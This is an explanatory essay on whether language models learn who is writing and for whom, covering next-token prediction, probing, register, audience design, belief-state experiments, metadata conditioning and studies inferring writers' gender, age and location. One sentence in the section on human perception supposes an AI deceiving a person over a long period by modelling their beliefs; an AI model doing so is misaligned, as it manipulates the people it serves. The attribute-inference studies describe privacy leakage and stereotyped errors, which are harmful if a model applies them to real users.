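# Do language models learn who is speaking, and to whom, from web text?

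## Background: next-word training, register and human perception

A physics PhD student and a six-year-old can both ask why the sky is blue. A good answer for the student mentions Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules redirect short-wavelength light far more strongly than long-wavelength light. A good answer for the child is that sunlight has all the colors of the rainbow in it, and the air bounces the blue around the most. A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of human writing. Researchers disagree about how much this training teaches it about who is asking, who is answering, and how the answer will come across.

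### Next-token prediction

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token the human writer used, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. The algorithm repeats this over a huge body of text, a stage that the standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), calls pretraining.

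The score for a single token is its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(token | all the tokens before it)

A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Training reduces log loss, which is the average surprisal over all the text. On average, log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. If three in ten writers would write "because" next at a certain point, the best probability for "because" is 0.3.

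The formula has no term for readers, children or truth. Information about people matters only so far as it makes their writing easier to predict. It can do this because text addressed to a child continues differently from text addressed to a physicist. *Language Models Model Us*, a write-up from the MATS research training program, measures how well a model understands a user by how low the surprisal of the user's words is, much as married couples can finish each other's sentences. The measure is neat but flawed, because a person who writes in clichés would count as deeply understood.

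A model trained only to predict the next word is called a base model. Given the line "Why is the sky blue?", it may continue with an answer or with more trivia questions, because many web pages look like that. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training, which uses examples of good replies, people's preferences between replies, or reinforcement learning (adjusting the model toward outputs that earn a high score). So when an assistant explains the sky simply to a child, the habit may come from pretraining on web text or from the people who wrote and rated its example replies. *Language Models Model Us* also raises the possibility that post-training creates a special role for "the user", so that a chat model's inferences about its user differ from its inferences about the author of other text. Base models therefore provide cleaner evidence of what models learn from web text,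 though evidence from assistants is more relevant to what people encounter in practice.

### Activations and probes

A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off those activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method, which applies easily to the sky example. A researcher would run a few thousand questions through the model, half from children and half from adults, and record the activations h at one layer. The researcher would then fit a direction w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the children's questions and negative for the adults', and test how well the same w and b sort questions not used in the fitting.

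A probe's high score is hard to interpret. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered much information even from networks with random weights. A probe can also memorize its training examples. To correct for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang trained the same probe on random labels and subtracted that accuracy from the real one. They called the difference selectivity. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 90% is weak evidence about what the network has learned. But Belinkov notes that this check suits properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend it to whole sentences. This is a problem here because a writer's age is a property of a whole text.

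In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) count a representation as learned only if a classifier as simple as the probe could not read the property directly from the input. This further check matters a great deal for writer inference (working out properties of an author from the text). If a child types "why is the ski bloo", a program that counts spelling mistakes could tell that the writer is a child, so a probe that does the same is not evidence that the model has learned to represent who is writing.

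### Register

The two answers about the sky contain the same physics and differ mostly in register, the variety of language that fits a situation's purpose, its medium and the relation between the parties. The linguists who popularized the term in the 1960s wanted to separate variation according to the *use* of language from variation according to the *user*. One of them, Michael Halliday, described situations in terms of field, tenor and mode. Field is what is going on, including the subject matter. Tenor is the participants' roles and relations to each other. Mode is the part language plays, including the channel, such as speech or writing. The student and the child share a field, and largely share a mode if both type their question into the same box, but the tenor differs.

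Douglas Biber's approach is better suited to measurement. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad describe a register by its situation, the linguistic features common in it, and the functions that connect the two. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are interacting, while a news report has few of them because the reporter is not addressing anyone in particular. Since these features appear in both registers but at different rates, an analyst has to count them across many texts. Researchers have since applied this method to the output of language models.

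Biber and Conrad treat the situation as more basic than the language. People say "you", for example, because they are in a conversation. A language model in training starts from the language instead: it receives the wording, sometimes with a heading or a username attached, and any information about the situation has to come from that text.

Register differs from dialect, genre and style. A dialect belongs to a group of speakers, such as the people of a region or a social class. Genre concerns the conventional structure of a complete text, such as a letter's greeting and sign-off, which may each occur only once. Style, as Biber and Conrad use the word, reflects the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period rather than a communicative purpose. These distinctions are not always clear, since the wording of "How come the sky's blue?" may reflect the asker's age or just the fact that the asker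 is talking to a parent.

### Audience design

Audience design is a speaker's adjustment of language to the people addressed. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Gregory Murphy used the phrase in 1982, and the sociolinguist Allan Bell developed the idea into a broader theory two years later. Bell (1984), in *Language style as audience design*, argued that variation within one person's speech is essentially a response to the audience. (He calls this variation "style", a wider use of the word than Biber and Conrad's.)

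Bell's best evidence came from New Zealand radio. Some stations shared studios, and the same newscaster might read for two stations on the same day. Bell found that newscasters spoke in consistently different styles for the different stations. William Labov's theory, the leading explanation of style at the time, was that people speak more formally when they pay more attention to their speech. But a professional has no obvious reason to pay systematically less attention on one station than on another.

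Bell also reexamined an experiment that Labov had relied on, in which a man spoke with or without masking noise in his ears, and either facing the interviewer or turned away. Without noise, turning away reduced his standard pronunciations of the "th" in words like "thing" from 96% to 72%, while noise had no consistent effect on that sound. For the "th" in "them", however, noise had a larger effect than turning away. These results come from only one speaker, so the newscasters are much better evidence.

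Bell divides a speaker's audience into four layers. The addressee is the person spoken to, auditors are other acknowledged members of the group, overhearers are people the speaker knows are there but has not included, and eavesdroppers are people the speaker does not know about. He expected each layer to influence the speaker less than the one before it, with eavesdroppers having no influence. Speakers can also design their language for an absent group they want to identify with, which Bell thought especially common in mass communication. Much web text fits that description, so the writer's intended audience is often not the person the text replies to.

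Bell holds that variation within one speaker derives from variation between speakers, so people sound more casual by borrowing features that other social groups use more often. The same feature can then signal either who is speaking or whom they are speaking to, which makes it hard for a person or a program to infer either from the words. Bell quotes Labov on the difficulty of telling "a casual salesman from a careful pipefitter" on a single variable. A short, plain question about the sky might come from a child or from a physicist planning a talk for children. More text usually helps, because a physicist will eventually use a word that a child would not.

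### What "human perception" can mean

People who ask whether language models have a model of human perception may mean different things, and the sky question is relevant to all of them.

One is sensory perception, or how people experience color, pitch or taste. Air scatters violet light more than blue, yet people see a blue sky, partly because sunlight contains less violet and partly because human eyes respond to it weakly. So a full answer to the student needs some facts about eyes. A model trained only on text gets those facts as written descriptions, along with what people have written about how blue looks.

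Another is whether a text will seem clear, new or believable to its reader. The student already knows that "the air bounces the blue light around", and the child wouldn't understand "intensity varies with the inverse fourth power of wavelength". *Language Models Model Us* focuses most on believability. A single claim that a listener finds incredible can end their trust, so a system that deceived someone over a long period would need a good model of what that person already believes.

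Social perception is how people judge one another, such as when they take a stranger for a child, an expert or a foreigner and treat them accordingly. Register and audience design belong mainly here, though adjusting to a reader's knowledge also depends on what that reader will find clear. Success at one kind of perception is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model could order shades of color exactly as people do and still misjudge what a beginner can follow.

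### Presence, use and faithfulness

The claim that a model "knows" it is dealing with a six-year-old could mean three things, each of which needs its own test. It could mean that researchers can recover information about the child from the model (presence), that the model's output depends on that information (use), or that the information matches real six-year-olds (faithfulness).

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes a similar set of conditions. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle get the property wrong. Faithfulness goes beyond her last condition because it depends on how wrong the activations actually are. *Representation in large language models* (2025)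 rejects her last condition as a requirement for representation, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within a particular task. That possibility is a good reason to test accuracy separately from use, whichever definition is right.

A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. It might identify the child's question with near-perfect accuracy while the model still answers with the inverse fourth power of wavelength. Belinkov, Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy built training data in which a linguistic property was useless for the model's task, and found that probes could still recover the property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concludes that probing should be used only to generate hypotheses.

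To test use, researchers intervene. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe two ways of doing it. Amnesic probing deletes the direction w that the probe found:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The altered activations h′ then go through the rest of the model. If the answer to the child turns into the answer to the student, the model was probably using the deleted information, although deletion can damage other information too. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Activation patching copies the relevant component from one run into another, for example from the child's question into the student's, to test whether the answer becomes more like the answer to the child.

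In the classic positive result, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network produced negative text when they fixed the unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The unit passes the tests of presence and use, and Li and colleagues describe it as a model of the writer's state of mind. They add that it is far from a complete account of the network, since the unit alone does not generally determine the next character.

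A model's output alone is weaker evidence, because the model could give simple answers to simply worded questions by matching short words with short words, without using any information about children. Li and colleagues make the general point with tic-tac-toe, where a lookup table can predict every board perfectly, but few people would say that it contains a model of the game.

**Use without faithfulness.** Even if the model carries information about the child and an intervention shows that its answer depends on it, a six-year-old may not be able to follow the answer. The answer is cheerful, has short sentences and compares light to bouncing balls, but these features may reflect adults' mistaken ideas about children. Adults wrote most of the text that addresses children and most of the dialogue that fictional children speak, and log loss rewards matching that text whether or not the adults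 were right. A model could therefore predict children's books extremely well and inherit every mistake in them about children. Probes and interventions examine only the model, so finding these mistakes requires testing the answer with actual six-year-olds.

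## The argument that predicting text requires working out who is speaking and to whom

The argument that language models must learn about people starts from their training objective and has four premises:

1. What a person writes depends on who the person is and whom the text is for.
2. A predictor that works out the writer and the audience from the text so far predicts the rest better.
3. Training finds a solution that does this.
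4. What the model works out then steers the text it produces.

Together, the premises imply that a model given the question "why is the ski bloo" will internally estimate that the asker is a child, and that its answer will depend on that estimate. Few people would dispute the first premise as a general claim about language. Bell's newscasters, for example, changed their speech when they changed stations. The second premise is mostly mathematics. The third and fourth are claims about what neural networks do in practice, and most of the disagreement is about the third.

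Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defends the last two premises as claims C1 and C2. C1 is that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of the people it mentions. C2 is that these representations then affect the model's predictions, much as a writer's state of mind affects what the writer says. He gives the example of Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects the two objects to fall at the same rate. When the prompt instead said Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and added that Pat is wrong.

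Pat is a weak example of a model inferring who wrote a text. The prompt states Pat's background, so GPT-3 had little to infer, and Pat is a character in the text rather than its author. OpenAI had also post-trained this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, so the behavior may not come from web text alone. But the example does show one model distinguishing its own account of physics from the beliefs of the person it describes.

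### Why inferring the writer lowers the loss

Let *a* stand for a combination of writer and audience, such as a child asking an adult. Whatever combinations are on the list, the laws of probability give:

p(next | text) = Σₐ p(a | text) · p(next | a, text)

The first factor, the posterior, is the probability of each combination of kind of writer and kind of audience, given the text so far. The second is the probability of the next word given that combination. The best prediction is therefore an average of the predictions for every combination, weighted by the posterior. These weights change as more of the text is read.

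Suppose a website publishes physics questions along with the replies they received. PhD students ask 90% of the questions and children ask 10%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) One question has wording that is 50 times likelier from a child than from a student. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

odds of a child = (0.1 / 0.9) × 50 ≈ 5.6, so p(child | question) ≈ 0.85

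The person who wrote the question is the audience for the reply, so estimating who that person is helps to predict the reply. Suppose that at some point in the reply, "bounces" has probability 0.02 if the reader is a child and 0.001 if the reader is a student, and "wavelength" has the reverse. A predictor that ignores the question's wording has to weight the child case at 10% and the student case at 90%, while one that uses the wording can weight them at 85% and 15%.

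| Next word | Probability at 10 to 90 | Probability at 85 to 15 | Bits saved by inferring the asker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bounces" | 0.0029 | 0.0171 | 2.6 |
| "wavelength" | 0.0181 | 0.0039 | −2.2 |

The inference saves about 2.6 bits if the next word is "bounces" and adds 2.2 bits if it is "wavelength". The second case will happen fairly often, since 15% of the people who word a question this way are students. The inference still saves bits on average because the real split is 85 to 15.

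Over a whole document, the saving depends on what the comparison is. Take an ideal predictor, which infers the asker from the text, and compare it with one that receives a label saying who the asker is. For a document with a child's question, the ideal predictor's probability satisfies:

p(document) = 0.1 · p(document | child) + 0.9 · p(document | student) ≥ 0.1 · p(document | child)

For a document from the rarer type of asker, the unlabeled predictor's total surprisal is therefore at most log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits higher than the labeled predictor's, however long the document is. For a student's document, the limit is log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits. On average, the label saves at most 0.1 × 3.3 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47 bits per document, which is the entropy of the asker's type, H(a). Even a label that identified one writer among a billion equally likely ones would save an ideal predictor at most 30 bits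 per document.

A predictor that never infers the asker has no such ceiling on its losses. It keeps blending at 10 to 90, so its loss on each "bounces" in a reply to a child is 2.8 bits higher than the labeled predictor's, and ten such words add 28 bits. The extra loss keeps growing with the length of the text unless the predictor infers who is asking. This is the strongest part of the argument, and it requires no assumptions about how a model works inside.

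Experiments with real authors also show that information about the writer helps a model predict text. *Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models* (2019) found that a language model made better predictions when it took the author into account. But one variant, which learned a separate vector for every author in every period, usually did worse than a model with no author information, because it could specialize too narrowly on each author's texts. *Human Language Modeling* (2022) treated the author as the common source of several documents. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) applied this approach to models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that adding an author's earlier writing during task-specific training significantly improved performance. In all three studies, the researchers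 gave the model either the author's identity or more of the author's text, whereas an ordinary model has to extract information about the author from a single document.

### Children as adults write them

The first premise creates a problem for the argument in the case of children. Six-year-olds write very little of the text on the web, so most sentences there that seem to come from a six-year-old were written by adults, such as a parent retelling a child's funny question. In the mixture formula, "a child" and "an adult writing as a child" are different values of *a*. If adults' versions outnumber real children's sentences by 20 to 1 in the training text, and the wording is equally likely from either, a perfect predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 21, or about 5%, to the writer being a real child.

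That 5% would be correct for the web but badly wrong for a homework app in a primary school. The predictor would also have learned what usually follows such a sentence on the web, which might be the parent's remark about how adorable it was, and that wouldn't help a child who wants to know about the sky.

The main problem is faithfulness. Adults still write differently for children than for physicists, so a model can learn to tell the two kinds of text apart, but only experiments can show how accurately models judge real writers.

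A model can learn to connect a way of writing with children even if nobody labels the training text, because plenty of labels appear in the text itself. A publisher's page gives a recommended age, a children's dictionary states its readership in the title, and a story puts "said the six-year-old" after a line of dialogue. Connecting these phrases with the style around them lowers the model's loss, because "ages 5 to 7" at the top of a page makes short words more likely further down. A model can also group similar texts without any labels, and then needs only a few labeled ones to connect the group with the word "child".

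The labels can be misleading, however. On the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, adults give simplified explanations to other adults. A model that learns to associate these explanations with five-year-olds because of the forum's name will write for five-year-olds in a way that suits adults with little background in the subject.

### Shortcuts, and form without meaning

The mixture formula holds for any probability distribution and any choice of *a*, including the writer's shoe size. A model could therefore compute the left side exactly without computing anything corresponding to the terms on the right. Inference would improve prediction, but that does not establish that a network performs it.

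A network might instead rely on surface shortcuts. For example, a predictor might use only the last five words of the reply, each twice as likely in a reply to a child as in a reply to a student. Those words would multiply the odds that the asker is a child by 32, raising the probability from 10% to 78%. This is close to the result from the predictor that uses the question. Such shortcuts fail when the clue is far away, for instance when the asker mentions being six and then pastes in two paragraphs of an encyclopedia.

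*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that the task a model trains on reveals little about how the model does it. This is a reply to the skeptical view that language models are giant n-gram models, which count how often short sequences of words occur. The paper's example is grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to succeed on new ones. The network's internal complexity often drops at the same moment, which would be odd if it were just storing more counts. The paper also points out that training gives a model no incentive to learn a distinction that never improves its predictions. Distinguishing children from physicists improves them because the two groups write differently enough, but distinguishing two physicists with the same habits may not.

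In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) raise the more basic objection that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and the communicative intent behind it. Web text contains the forms but not the intents, so on this view a model cannot learn what writers are trying to do, however much text it is trained on.

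A small experiment by Andreas is relevant to both objections. He imagined an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with every statement in an article drawn from what its author believes and no indication of who the author was. He then trained a network to predict the articles. (It was an LSTM, an older design than the transformers that now dominate.)

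A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy. If each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large with no overlap, the best possible accuracy is also about 98%, because one O-type author in 16 would draw all five statements from a single set and look like an A or a B. The probe's success is not very impressive by the standard that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed, since counting A and B statements would also identify the author type.

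The second half of the experiment is more convincing. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average state from A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time, compared with 31% without the intervention.

So a network can learn which statements tend to come from the same kind of person without any direct evidence about that person. Bender and Koller could fairly object that this is not learning meaning. An archivist who cannot read Finnish might sort a box of Finnish letters by author and still not know what any of them says. But the argument about writers and audiences requires only that the network can group statements this way and has enough text to connect the groups with words like "child" and "physicist". The argument's more serious weakness is that real writers do not fall into three distinct types.

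### Belief states

Research on belief states tests the third premise with hidden variables that are harder to track. It uses hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move at random among hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can maintain a belief state, meaning a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. This is p(a | text) for an *a* that can change partway through. When a new token x arrives, the observer updates the belief state η to:

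η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of moving from the first to the second while emitting x. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the hidden state never changes, as when one author writes a whole document, the update is the Bayes' rule calculation used for the child and the student, repeated at every token.

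In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the output of such machines, then fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct belief states. For one machine with three hidden states, the correct belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the activations contained the same fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed to the center of the triangle.

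Another of their machines has 36 belief states, many of which give identical probabilities for the next token. The trained network kept these states apart, which would be unnecessary if it represented only the next token's probabilities. Distances between its internal representations matched the distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the distances between next-token probabilities poorly (R² = 0.31). Keeping the states apart helps the network predict later tokens. In the same way, a reply to a child and a reply to a student might both start with "The", with the asker's age affecting only the words that come after.

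These transformers were trained only on the output of one machine. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, all trained on ordinary data. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 machines, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to appear in the training data. The models' predictions settled after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Linear probes then recovered the belief states with peak R² values from 0.83 to 0.99. Putting an unrelated belief state into the activations made the predictions much worse, while putting in the correct one left them nearly as good as before.

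Balcells and colleagues take the shortcut explanation seriously. On their four main examples, the largest Qwen model predicted only about as well as a rule that looks at the last 4 to 11 letters, so its accuracy alone could come from such a rule. The probes and interventions are good evidence against that explanation. But the researchers selected machines that the models could predict well, and random sequences of F, Q and V are very different from text written by a person.

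Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, studied a case closer to that of a writer. One language model wrote ordinary-looking text while a program nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, switching direction about every 20 tokens. The nudges faintly affected word choice, and each token provided only about 0.1 bits of information about the current direction. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A probe of its activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated.

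A weak, unlabeled influence on word choice is a reasonable stand-in for a writer's mood or age, so this result is probably the best support from this line of work for the third premise as it applies to people. But it comes from probes, so it shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. The eight directions also occur naturally in language, and a control model trained on text without nudges beat random guessing too.

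There is less evidence from full-size models reading ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B for the triangles and similar shapes that belief states would form, and found 13 candidates. Such shapes can arise by accident, so the paper tested whether a position within the shape helped to predict anything beyond what the shape's individual parts predicted. Five candidates passed at least one version of the test, and none of the controls did. The paper calls this preliminary evidence, which seems right.

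### Telling a model the source

Pretraining usually discards information about where a document came from. Several experiments in 2025 added some of it back as metadata, such as the document's web address. The address "en.wikipedia.org", for example, reveals a lot about how the author writes and for whom, though it does not identify the author. These experiments are useful because they compare models that have to infer the source with models that receive it.

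In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each document's domain name in front of it for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched a standard model's average benchmark score with 33% less data. Random strings worked just as well as real names, provided that each site kept its own string, so the benefit seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together. However, the labels did not make the model better at predicting text. Its perplexity, which rises with average surprisal, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the standard model.

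Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the results of that exact recipe. But when they mixed documents with and without their web addresses throughout training, their model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. The advantage appeared when the test prompts included five worked examples but not when they included none. Broad labels for topic, format and quality gave no speedup, though Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that finer labels for topic and quality did help. They also explained the faster fall in training loss with full addresses by noting that an address often contains words from the page's title, which the model can copy.

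Fan and colleagues also trained probes to tell which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article. Of the models they compared, the standard one gave the lowest accuracy in the middle layers, which suggests that models don't learn everything they could about authorship from ordinary pretraining. But the test is easy. Probes of later layers reached 100% accuracy, and journalists tend to have their own subjects, so a probe may identify the subject rather than the writer.

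Labels can also make a model worse at inferring the labeled information from text alone. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated text from 32 artificial grammars. They trained some models with labels describing the grammar in half of the examples, and others with no labels. Given the first five tokens of an unlabeled text, models trained without labels continued it grammatically 81% of the time. Models trained with full labels never did, and probes could identify the grammar from their activations no better than chance. Given 50 tokens, the two groups did about equally well.

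A model apparently gets less practice at inferring who is writing and for whom if it is often given that information. Ordinary web text seldom states either, so by this logic ordinary pretraining should be good practice for inferring both.

But the same experiment is a problem for the third premise. All the models had nearly the same average loss on unlabeled text, even at the early positions where probe results differed so much between them. Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a version of the mixture formula. In their account, the models trained with labels were worse at p(a | text) but better at p(next | a, text), and the two effects canceled out. If so, a low loss doesn't prove that a model is good at inferring who wrote the text, because the model could be making up for poor inference in other ways.

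### From inference to output

The metadata experiments provide some of the clearest evidence for the fourth premise. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses in front of the same questions. Their model scored 53.6% on a test of common sense with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. Starting with Wikipedia's address also made the generated text less toxic, though the effect was smaller for the standard model. Nobody had added labels to the standard model's training text, so it must have picked up an association between the address and a way of writing from ordinary web pages.

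Fan and colleagues also exaggerated the effect by computing the model's scores for each possible next word with and without a label, then multiplying the difference. Steering a model toward a kind of writer can easily make its answers less accurate. The model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup" when the label was for a personal blog about fashion and beauty and the multiplier was 2.

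A base model also treats its own words as evidence about the situation, so one unlucky word early in a reply can move the rest of it toward the wrong reader. Andreas notes that a model does not start out committed to one set of beliefs, and that information about the speaker enters bit by bit as the model samples each word. In the example of the physics website, the odds that the asker was a child were 5.6 to 1. Those odds can change during the reply without any new information from the asker. If the model samples "bounces", which is 20 times likelier in a reply to a child, the probability of a child rises to 99%. If it samples "wavelength", the probability falls to 22%.

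The fourth premise is weaker than the claim that the model picks a person and then thinks as that person would, though the two are easy to confuse. The persona selection model, on which post-training selects one of the characters a base model has learned to play, relies on the weaker claim. Predicting what a person will write can take quite different work from writing it. A web page might list a large number followed by its two prime factors. The page's author began with the primes and multiplied them, but a model predicting the text from left to right has to factor the number. A model can also predict a child's spelling without becoming bad at spelling, by giving "bloo" a suitable probability after a child's words and a tiny one after a physicist's.

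This argument is correct about the task, but it doesn't show what a particular network has learned. A model might do its best thinking in order to predict what a human would write, or it might reach good answers *by* predicting what a human would write. A researcher could partly distinguish these possibilities by asking a model directly for the outcome of an election, then asking it to continue an analyst's step-by-step reasoning about the same election. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from following human steps.

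For a predictor with limited computing power, imitation may also be the most efficient method. A child who adds 47 and 38 and forgets to carry the one will write 75, and the simplest way to predict the 75 is to add the columns without carrying. Typing slips have no such pattern, so a limited predictor does better to give them all a small probability than to model the finger movements that cause them.

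## What models can tell about a writer from the text alone

In the belief-state experiments, researchers built the hidden variable into artificial text, so they knew its value at every token. To test whether a model can infer traits of human writers, researchers need texts by people whose age, sex or education is on record. They usually use a forced-choice test, in which they show the model a text, ask a question with a fixed set of answers, such as "Is the author male or female?", and compare the reply with the record.

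The result means little without a base rate. If 93% of the authors in a collection are straight, a program that always answers "straight" will be right 93% of the time without using the text.

The quality of the information about the writers matters too. Some collections use forms that the writers filled in, while others rely on annotators' judgments. *SPARC* (2026) describes two other approaches. RedDust labels more than 300,000 Reddit users by searching their posts for phrases that disclose facts such as their profession. SynthPAI uses comments that language models wrote while playing invented people. This protects privacy, but a model that can identify a 60-year-old invented by another model may fail to identify a real one.

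### The dating-profile test

*Language Models Model Us* reports a 2024 test of GPT-3.5, then a widely used chat model. The texts averaged 300 words and came from 2012 profiles on the dating site OKCupid, whose users had also stated their age, sex and so on. The researchers recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to each possible answer, which let them compute a Brier score as well as accuracy:

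Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability a predictor gives to answer k, and yₖ is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. A perfect prediction scores 0, and complete certainty in a wrong answer scores 2. The baseline is a predictor that ignores the text and gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the population.

| Property | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score |
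|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Education | 56% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 53% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

GPT-3.5 easily beat the baseline on gender, education and ethnicity, but did worse on sexuality by both measures. It scored 67% on sexuality in a group that is 93% straight, so at least a quarter of the profiles must have belonged to straight people it mislabeled.

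The two measures disagree on age. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest probability, whereas the Brier score also penalizes misplaced confidence. A predictor that is right 66% of the time would score 0.45 if it always gave its answer a probability of 66%, and 0.68 if it always gave 100%. GPT-3.5 scored 0.53, between the two, so it could distinguish older writers from younger ones to some extent but was overconfident.

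GPT-3.5 was poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities didn't match the real frequencies. With a well-calibrated model, 80% of the writers given an 80% probability of being over 30 really are over 30. When the researchers adjusted GPT-3.5's probabilities to fit the true answers, its Brier score for age improved to 0.31, but its accuracy rose by only a point. The adjustment shows what someone with labeled data could extract from the model, which is more than the model's original probabilities provide.

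The researchers ran two checks on how well GPT-3.5 infers gender. They first discarded profiles containing words that explicitly gave away the author's gender, leaving only implicit cues, such as hints in wording or context. Accuracy fell only from 90% to 88%. They then tested the model on PERSUADE 2.0, a dataset of student essays on set topics that was too recent to be in its training data, and accuracy was 80%. These results suggest that GPT-3.5 was not just remembering old profiles and did not need people to describe themselves.

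### Newer models and their stereotypes

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested nine models on 520 Reddit users and eight properties, including location, income and age. GPT-4's first guess matched the recorded answer 85.5% of the time. In one example, a commenter complains about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, a city known for that maneuver. Larger models did better. Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. However, a brief comparison on the dating profiles found no clear difference between GPT-3.5 and a newer GPT-4 model. Larger models may gain most from clues that require factual knowledge, such as hook turns.

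The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. The researchers produced the labels themselves by reading the comments, and the main test used only labels they were at least "quite certain" about, so it covered writers who had revealed something about themselves. The figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4 or the researchers were right about the actual person.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had better labels. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with facts those people reported about themselves. After removing messages in which users stated such facts, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer them from the rest. Their results for each group work out to these accuracies:

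| Property | Always guessing the commonest answer | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 76% |
| Age, in four brackets | 40% | 52% |

Country was probably the easiest trait to predict partly because Brazilians can be identified by their use of Portuguese. A conventional classifier predicted age almost as well as the language model did, so most of the evidence of age may be in surface features of the text.

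The errors followed stereotypes. Llama correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and it didn't identify the age group of any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Its explanations linked technical questions to men and contemporary interests to young people.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, looked for the same kind of error in newer models. People aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered an exam question about happiness by hand. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and hedged, and the 45-year-old's was a joke about hockey tickets. Given the three answers and the three labels, Claude Fable 5 matched the 17-year-old's answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials, but DeepSeek V4 in only 4 of 42. Across all three answers, DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, though its stated confidence averaged 88%. When Lee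 asked for an age without offering labels, even Fable 5's estimate for the 17-year-old fell within the allowed margin only 26% of the time.

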